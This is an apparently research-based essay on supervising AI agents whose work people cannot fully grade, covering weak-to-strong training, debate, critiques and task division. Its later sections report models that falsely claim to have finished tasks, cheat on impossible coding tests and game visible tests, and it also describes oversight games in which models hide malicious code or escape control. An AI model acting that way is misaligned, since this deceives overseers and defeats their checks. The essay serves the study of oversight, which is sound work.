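The most obvious objection to all these experiments is that small models and people make different mistakes. To test whether the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. Students generally kept improving during training when the errors were random, but they learned the errors much faster when the researchers reversed the labels of the longest examples. Human raters' preference for long answers is closer to the second kind of error, so results with small models may well be too optimistic about learning from human feedback.

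One answer is to repeat the experiment with people. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. This would be a fairly direct test, but none of the 2026 experiments described here did anything similar.

A second objection is that the strong models had probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so the labels only had to draw out what people had already written down. Pretraining data would not include such answers for superhuman tasks. To address this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But the images still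 contained everything needed to tell a cat from a dog, which may not be true of the data behind a superhuman skill.

How much this objection matters depends on the goal. A developer who wants a model to give better medical advice than its lay raters could would be happy for it to draw on what doctors have written, as in Cotra's example of GPT-3 and health questions. The objection is much stronger for tasks that no person does well.

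The third concern is that a very capable student may be good at predicting its supervisor. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging. But those students had not trained on text written by small language models, whereas every large model has trained on vast amounts of text written by people. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence method.

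That test is extreme because the student could read off the label. Still, it shows that neither method protects a student that can easily predict its supervisor. This supports Yudkowsky's premise about regular errors. Anchoring, early stopping and filtering are all meant to keep the student from learning those errors, but choosing how strongly to apply them requires at least some correct answers.

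### Which tasks favour a gain

Agents are most likely to surpass their raters on tasks that people have written about extensively and that have right answers the raters often miss. Diagnosing a common illness from its symptoms is more promising than predicting which joke a particular audience will like. It also helps if raters are right most of the time and their mistakes don't follow a pattern the model can easily learn, such as favouring answers that are long or that agree with them.

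The labels should include hard cases, even if some of those labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. The filtering experiment also favoured easier puzzles, so its higher average doesn't rule out the same problem. A developer who drops every case the raters find difficult may get a model that excels on easy cases without improving on the hard ones, where it is needed most.

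To check a particular task, a developer can collect a few hundred cases with trusted answers, keep them out of training, and test the model before and after it learns from the raters' labels. The cases that the raters got wrong need a separate count. Suppose the results for 500 cases are these:

| Cases | Model right before training | Model right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 350 that raters got right | 240 | 330 |
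| 150 that raters got wrong | 90 | 60 |
| All 500 | 330 (66%) | 390 (78%) |

The model is now more accurate than the raters, who were right 70% of the time. But it gets at least 30 cases wrong that it got right before preference training. The raters were wrong on all of those cases, and their labels taught the model some of their mistakes. Before paying for more labels, the developer should try stopping training earlier or keeping the model closer to the pretrained one, and then test the chosen version on new cases.

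## Check whether the task can be divided into parts people can judge

People who cannot judge a long or technical piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. A developer can divide the work itself, so that a model does each part separately, or have the agent do the whole task and divide only the judging, so that different people or assistants check different aspects of the result. For example, a novel would probably be incoherent if twelve authors each wrote a chapter without seeing the others, but different readers could check one author's novel for plot, grammar and historical detail.

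Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most of these methods divide a hard task into easier ones.

### Training assistants to help with the judging

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simple tasks help people judge the work of agents trained on harder ones. Suppose a developer wants an agent that writes 200-page reports on a country's electricity supply. Checking one would take a rater weeks, so the developer builds up to it:

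1. Raters train an assistant to find the passage in a cited source that supports or contradicts a claim. They can judge its work by reading the claim and the passage.
2. With this assistant's help, raters train another assistant to say whether a section's conclusion follows from its claims.
3. With help from both assistants, raters compare whole reports, and the developer trains the writing agent on their choices.

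This assumes that judging is easier than doing, because each assistant needs a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. The checks also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a report leaves out inconvenient facts, the agent can leave them out whenever that improves its score on the other checks. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the judging and another point out what the proposal omits. They do not settle whether an early assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones later, or whether training could dampen them, for example by using several assistants for the same check.

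### How small errors add up

Suppose a report has twenty parts, a rater judges each part correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty judgments are right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Accuracy on each part | 5 parts | 20 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
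| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If three raters judge every part and err independently, their majority verdict on each part is right 99.9% of the time, and all twenty verdicts are right 98% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the chance that all twenty verdicts are right stays at 67%.

A rater's errors can also cluster in particular reports. In the extreme case, she wrongly approves every part of 2% of reports and judges the rest correctly. Then all twenty verdicts are right for 98% of reports, which looks much better than 67%. But training favours whatever the rater wrongly approves. If she approved those reports because they cited a journal that her assistant always trusts, the agent may learn to cite it everywhere, and she will then misjudge more than 2% of reports.

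Parts that are each sound can also be wrong in combination. One section of the electricity report might use a forecast of falling demand and another a forecast of rising demand, each from a respectable source. Checking twenty parts against each other means judging 190 pairs. A rater who judges each pair correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of them right only 2% of the time. Even with 99.9% accuracy on each pair, the figure is 83%.

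Preference training can often work without perfect verdicts, though. Suppose a rater compares two twenty-part reports, one with no flaws and one with a single flawed part. She counts the flawed parts she finds in each, picks the report with fewer, and guesses if they tie. If she judges each part with 98% accuracy, she picks the better report about 85% of the time. If the worse report has five flawed parts, she almost always picks the better one. Judging part by part can therefore teach an agent to make fewer mistakes even when raters seldom get every part right. It is much less useful where one mistake ruins the whole result, as in a mathematical proof or a security review.

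### Book summaries built from chapter summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) divided both the summarising and the judging into parts. A program cut each book into about 200 short passages. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.

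Raters compared summaries at each level, judging them only against the text the model had just summarised, so they didn't have to read the book. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes carried over from each step to the next.

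The agent therefore didn't usually surpass the people who read the books. The experiment also can't show whether chapter summaries make people better judges, because it didn't compare raters who had the summaries with raters who didn't, or with a model judging alone.

It did include an experiment that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive. For summaries of single passages, training on 10,000 human-written examples and about 10,000 comparisons worked clearly better than training on 20,000 examples. The same group of labellers supplied both, and each comparison took them about a third as long as writing an example.

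### Critiques that point to possible flaws

An assistant can also divide the judging by pointing out possible flaws one at a time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers listed everything wrong with summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. Labellers who also saw up to eight critiques by a model found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none.

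Labellers who saw the model's critiques might have been accepting whatever it suggested. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% for the unassisted. The model's critiques therefore helped labellers, but the experiment didn't measure how many hidden flaws the model would have found alone.

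Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could detect flaws that their written critiques left out. They had a model write several answers to the same question and picked the best in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The other used its written critiques, with people judging whether these were valid and how serious the flaws were. The answers chosen using the model's estimate were better, so the estimate must have contained information missing from the critiques. This difference didn't consistently shrink in larger models. A rater who relies on a model's critiques may therefore miss problems the model has already detected.

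In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They used preference training to train a version of GPT-4, called a critic, to review code. Contractors hid bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then compared reviews of the altered programs. The critic caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

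On a separate set of ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints because the reviewers had deleted some of the critic's comments.

The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, which would be harder to point to. They also didn't train a model on the assisted reviews, so the experiment shows that judging improved, but not whether this would produce a better agent. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. If every rater uses the same critic, those biases lead them all to make the same errors.

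### Whether assisted people beat the model alone

If an assistant judges more accurately alone than with a person, adding the person makes the training signal worse. Experiments should therefore compare assisted people with the assistant alone as well as with unassisted people. Three experiments allow these comparisons because their questions had known answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit. On the exam questions, participants found it helpful to divide the problem themselves, either by asking for single facts and definitions before the main question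 or by asking about each possible answer in a separate conversation.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The human judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotes came from it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers accepted the verdict when the checker was fairly confident. People judged the other 280 sentences, using the quotes and search results the checker found.

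| Experiment | Unassisted people | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Khan and colleagues, debates about stories | 60% | 92.5% | 88% |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 81% | 88% | 91% |

People working with the model beat both unassisted people and the model alone in the first and third experiments. In the second, they beat unassisted people but not a model that could read the story, although the people and the model did not answer exactly the same questions. Khan and colleagues kept the story from the judges to imitate a future in which AI systems have information that people don't.

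Bowman and colleagues had only five participants for each task, and left out the best one in each group because that person did better unassisted than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which could have taught them when to trust the model. Raters judging questions with no known answer wouldn't have that advantage. On the exam questions, even the answers the group was most confident in were wrong 19% of the time.

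Later results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two follow-up studies on subjects where people were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. In these studies, more elaborate kinds of help had no overall advantage over just consulting the model. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The earlier results may have been better because the 2022 model was weak enough for its users to catch many of its mistakes.

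The fact-checking experiment succeeded partly because it used people only where they could improve on the AI checker. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority judgment of unassisted people was right 71.3%.

Showing individual raters quotes and search results raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the checker got right, and didn't lower it on sentences the checker got wrong. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and its verdict on each claim, they followed its mistakes too, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. An assistant that divides a task into claims can therefore help raters more by showing evidence for each claim than by saying whether the claim is true.

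The benefit also depended on the raters' skill. By a later round, individual raters working unassisted had improved from 75% to 83% on all sentences. The quotes no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A developer should therefore repeat this kind of test as raters gain experience.

### Debate when the judge is weaker

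Debate divides the judging by giving each debater a reason to attack the weakest part of the other's case. The judge then has to decide only the points in dispute. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a more persuasive single adviser argued for an answer that could be right or wrong. The difference matters because preference training also rewards persuasiveness.

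The benefit of debate seems to depend heavily on what information the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On tasks such as maths and logic, where everyone had the same information, it helped little or not at all. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than judges of debates.

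In this experiment, when a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were as likely to believe it when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. They rejected wrong choices more often in debates, which is some evidence that training on debate verdicts would reinforce fewer of the model's mistakes. Because no people took part, the experiment can't show whether assisted people beat unassisted people or the model.

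Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. From the results, they calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each one supervised a somewhat stronger system, which then became the next overseer.

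For a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about ten times as many points as the weaker one, the calculated success rates were:

| Game | Overseers succeed |
|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge has to pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players have to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden malicious function in code | 10.0% |
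| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, as the earlier one multiplied accuracies across parts of a report.

These numbers are rough because the games were simple, the models were following instructions to deceive, and the calculation ignores dependence between steps. The trends behind them are more informative. In debates, stronger models made better judges but did not win more often as debaters. In the code game, general ability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked, not because they hid it better.

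### Tasks that resist division

In some tasks, quality depends largely on how the parts fit together. Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A detective novel can mention the crucial clue in a sentence that looks trivial until the last chapter. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in small details, none important enough for a chapter summary. Even the model's better book summaries often read like lists of events.

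Some tasks can be divided only into parts that are still matters of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about the experiment's relevance as much as about the full question, and a mistake there could invalidate the conclusion.

An argument can also have many steps that all look reasonable and a flaw that nobody can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces this to Beth Barnes, who described it in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into, say, 100 smaller ones, knowing that at least one must be false but not which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the argument fails. If only one of the smaller claims is false, a judge who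 checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would also reject some correct ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it can find a stable way to divide the claim into solvable parts. A division is stable, roughly, if small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. However, the method rejects arguments with unstable divisions, even when they are true.

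*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* studies the same property using a known mathematical measure, fractional block sensitivity. It roughly counts how many separate groups of parts could each overturn the conclusion if the judge were wrong about them. For a proof that needs all 20 of its steps, the measure is 20. If a conclusion needs only a majority of 21 studies and all of them support it, the judge would have to be wrong about at least 11 to overturn it. The measure is then just under 2, so dividing the judging is much safer than it is for the proof.

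### What defenders of division reply

Some of the failures came from a crude method of dividing the work. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to cut books into passages of similar length, and provided only earlier summaries as context for each passage. They wanted raters to consult the original text, but their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. Later models, such as R1-Zero, can handle far more text. A model could also learn where to divide a particular task.

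Kenton and colleagues point out that they didn't train the debaters to win, and that judging a debate was unfamiliar to their judges, which had mostly been trained to answer questions directly. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already relied on a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

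It may also be possible to divide the judging by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that are beyond any single expert, but where each expert can rule out some answers. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to say that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. In the simplest case, each question has *K* possible answers and experts rule out one wrong answer at random. A model's accuracy is then

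$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1) \times \text{share of the model's answers that experts rule out}$$

If there are five possible diseases and experts rule out a model's diagnosis 5% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, even though nobody has made a full diagnosis. This assumes the experts never rule out the correct disease.

Finally, a division doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that it helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but leaves open how often this is true of AI safety research. The replies are most convincing for tasks like fact-checking, where people can inspect the evidence for each part and no single mistake decides the overall result. They are much less convincing for a novel, or for an argument that depends on every step.

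### How to test a proposed division

A developer can test a division before using it for training:

1. Collect outputs from the current agent whose flaws are already known. Include flaws inside a single part, such as a false claim, and flaws between parts, such as a contradiction or an omission.
2. Mix them with sound outputs and assign similar raters at random to judge whole outputs, separate parts, or separate parts with an assistant. Give each group the same total time per output, or a benefit may come from the extra hours.
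3. Have the assistant judge the same outputs alone.
4. Count how many flawed outputs each group accepts, with separate totals for the two kinds of flaw, and how many sound ones it rejects.

Suppose 60 reports have a flaw inside one part, another 40 have a flaw between parts, and all groups reject about the same number of sound reports:

| Who judges | Accepted, flaw inside a part (of 60) | Accepted, flaw between parts (of 40) | Total accepted |
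|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with whole reports | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Raters with separate parts | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| Raters with parts and an assistant | 9 | 34 | 43 |
| Assistant alone | 12 | 38 | 50 |

Raters who judge parts with an assistant's help beat both unassisted raters and the assistant alone, so the division helps overall. But they miss 34 of the 40 flaws between parts, while people who read whole reports miss 20. Training an agent on the divided verdicts would do little to discourage contradictions and might well produce more of them. The developer should add a rater who reads each report from start to finish, looking only for contradictions and omissions, then rerun the test with the same total time.

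## Choosing supervision for work that people cannot grade

The six checks can lead a developer to supervise one task quite differently from another. The table applies them to a software change, a short story, and an assessment of whether a new AI system is safe.

| Check | Software change | Short story | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is judging easier than doing? | Yes for whether it works, less so for whether it will be easy to maintain | Yes, readers can pick out stories they couldn't have written | Often for a single experiment, but researchers disagree about the whole |
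| Can raters see the outcome? | Tests show behaviour at once, but maintenance problems appear later | Mostly, if they read to the end | No, serious harm would appear only after release |
| Does success come often enough? | Yes for routine changes, less often for hard ones | Yes, readers usually prefer one of two stories | Nobody can label attempts reliably enough to know |
| Are errors random or shared? | Some of both | Mostly differences in taste, not errors | Many are shared, because reviewers and studies rely on the same assumptions |
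| What does the pretrained model know? | A great deal of public code | A great deal of fiction, but not what readers are tired of this year | Research on earlier and weaker systems |
| Can people judge it in parts? | Mostly | Poorly | They can judge single experiments, but not so easily how to weigh them together |

### A software change

When a model fixes a bug, tests can show within minutes whether the program now does what it should, but not whether other programmers will find the fix easy to read and extend.

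METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes to three open-source projects. The fixes came from runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes with tests. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted and didn't tell the maintainers where any fix came from.

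The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model would score 100% if the maintainers accepted its fixes as often as the human ones. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had functional failures that the tests missed, such as breaking existing code or not solving the reported problem.

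These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR doesn't conclude that models are unable to satisfy maintainers. The 68% is just as informative for training, because it shows how noisy a single maintainer's verdict is. On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of their disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Comparisons from several maintainers would average out some of that noise.

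A developer can also write down the maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-task benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, setting out what a change must do before they would accept it. Programs run the tests and check that the change doesn't touch unrelated files, and a language model judges readability and design against the written criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

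One task required a single function to handle every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each. The maintainer had made proper use of the function an essential criterion, so these solutions failed.

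Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted totals across the criteria, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Cognition also reports that models still have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change.

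For this task, a developer should use tests for everything that tests can check and maintainers' choices for the rest. The developer should hide some tests from the agent. If the agent's results improve on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones, it has probably learned to satisfy the visible tests instead of fixing the bugs. Tests can also reject solutions that work because, as OpenAI points out, programmers often write them to confirm one particular change. The developer can also measure maintainability directly, though only later, by recording how often people have to undo or rewrite an accepted change over the next six months.

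### A short story

If the aim is a story that its readers enjoy, their approval largely defines success. To measure that approval, the developer can ask readers to compare stories directly, or can write a list of criteria and have a language model apply it. The second method is much cheaper, but it works well only if people can put into words what they like.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such lists leave out. Instead of asking raters to compare texts, they collected 317 million judgements that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, including upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they compared three predictors of people's choices:

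- The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change passes its tests.
- The second added written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", and a language model applied them.
- The third was a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with the scores on the criteria as extra information.

They tested how often each predictor gave a text that people had favoured a higher score than one they hadn't, where guessing would score 50%. For stories on a Reddit forum, the written criteria reached 66.5% and the full model 79.2%. The articulable share, the part of the predictable preference that written criteria capture, is then

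$$\frac{66.5 - 50}{79.2 - 50} \approx 57\%$$

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more than these field-wide figures. The criteria missed 28% of the predictable preference in one coding task and none for expert lists of the best stories. The share they miss therefore depends on who is judging as well as on the kind of text, and it tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement.

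Spangher and colleagues checked whether they had found too few criteria or worded them badly. They gathered criteria with four search methods, estimated how much more searching would add, and improved the wording until further changes stopped helping, but the gap remained. Two people then read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Novelty is especially hard to judge from a list of criteria because it depends on what other people have already written.

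The difference affects which story ranks first. The full model's top choice among several stories matched Reddit users' favourite about six percentage points more often than the criteria's did. When Spangher and colleagues had language models write new stories and ranked them, the criteria favoured escalating plots and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. An agent trained on the criteria would probably drift towards escalating plots and dialogue, but they haven't trained one to test this.

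The study recommends written criteria for tasks with small gaps and more human involvement for tasks with large ones. It also suggests that AI may never surpass people in tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as creative writing. But it measured how well models predict choices, not how well they write, so its results don't support a prediction that strong. An agent can write better stories than its readers can, even though it can't surpass their judgement of what they enjoy.

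For stories, the developer should pay people from the intended audience to read complete stories and compare them. Written criteria can still cover simple requirements, such as length. After training, readers who supplied no training data should compare the agent's new stories with those from before training. If the agent's scores on the criteria rise but these readers don't prefer the new stories, the criteria have left out something that matters. Some readers should also read ten of the new stories in a row, because each story might win its comparison with the same trick, such as a surprising last line, which would become obvious only by the fourth or fifth story.

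### Whether a new AI system is safe

In the third task, an AI company wants to know whether its new system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. AI agents could soon do much of the research needed to answer this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming. Bowkis and his colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

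Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it show one. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no evidence for it.

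A safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks because the company can't safely put the system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the new system. Work that looks crisp also involves such judgments. For example, an agent that automates the search for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

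#### Why approval doesn't show that the work is correct

Training an agent on reviewers' approval teaches it to produce research they find convincing. This also makes the research more accurate when the reviewers judge well, but it can make errors harder to find when they are systematically wrong.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After the agent trains on their approval, its reports contain 10 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones.

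| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reports | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 74 | 13 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 37 |

More errors now get through to the final assessment, even though the agent makes half as many, because reviewers find far fewer of them. Finding fewer errors also makes the work seem much more reliable.

Human researchers also want their work to impress reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Training optimises an agent for approval more strongly, and its mistakes may not resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. People might also be unable to follow some of an agent's arguments. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the agents may eventually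 design the measures of success that later research relies on.

Current models make many errors that are fairly easy to catch. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes try to look successful when they have failed, but nobody has measured how often experts miss errors of judgement.

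Scientists usually correct such errors over time, because later experiments fail or a product doesn't work. But a company may discover an error in a safety assessment only after it has released a dangerous system.

#### Why many favourable studies may add little

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the new system isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

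Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and that each of the ten papers' results is four times as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 4<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about a million to one. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. The odds against scheming are then only about 10 to 1, or a 9% chance of scheming. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would hardly change this.

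Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same method, but others are hidden in the agents' shared training data or in assumptions that all the reviewers accept. The company could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. According to the paper, debate and recursive reward modelling don't solve this either, because they assume the parts are easy to combine. The report suggests looking at how engineers build safety cases for other technologies, as some of these cases map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

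### Leike's case for judging alignment research

Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he worked at OpenAI, he argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is easier to judge than to do. If he is right, agents can do most of the research while people check it and discard whatever they can't check.

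Leike's main evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet in an experiment, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and agreed on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree because they share mistaken standards. Leike claims only that the experiment supports his view for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

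Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human research would struggle too. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people can judge an agent's research well enough to rely on it.

Leike also names cases in which judging may be harder than doing the work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. Reviewers may also have to check suspicious code without running it, and he thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch.

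In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), by then at Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team made them a focus of its 2025 research on scalable oversight. He still expects automated research to work. Researchers can measure progress on several problems, including weak-to-strong generalisation and how often a model misbehaves when another model tries to provoke it. The first automated researcher also needs to be only about as good as people at alignment research, so people should be able to read and understand its work. Some decisions need good judgment, such as which experiments are worth running, but the automated researcher could run many experiments and have the most interesting results replicated. He adds that such decisions take up only a very small part of researchers' time.

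One reader replied that human science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and correct each other. Research by one model, or by several closely related ones, would lose much of this protection. The reader also doubted that anyone could check the fuzzy judgments separately, because an agent makes dozens of them just while writing a program and choosing what to plot.

Both Leike and Bowkis et al. expect agents to do much of the measurable work, and neither thinks anyone has a reliable method for hard fuzzy tasks. Leike expects people to notice and correct bad judgments as agents gradually improve. But Bowkis et al. think that people will miss some of them however carefully they read, and that a company can't safely learn from a mistaken release.

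Leike's case is convincing for experiments with clear results, but much less so for the final assessment. A researcher might need only an afternoon to decide that a test on a weaker model also applies to the new one, yet that decision can determine the conclusion. The measurable problems are also measurable because someone has the right answers. The Claude agents that improved weak-to-strong training had such answers to guide them, but nobody has the answer to whether a new system is scheming.

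### Four kinds of supervision

The table sets out the main choices. A developer can use more than one of them on the same task.

| Supervision | Where it works best | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Raters compare outputs directly | Approval defines success, or raters can see and judge the outcome | Approval rises but accuracy on cases with known answers doesn't |
| A program or measurement checks results | Success has a clear test that is hard to game | Results improve on visible checks but not on hidden ones |
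| Assistants help raters judge | People can confirm a flaw once someone points it out | Raters with assistants miss as many planted flaws as before |
| The agent trains on easier tasks | The easier task needs the same skill as the hard one | Accuracy falls as test tasks become less like the training tasks |

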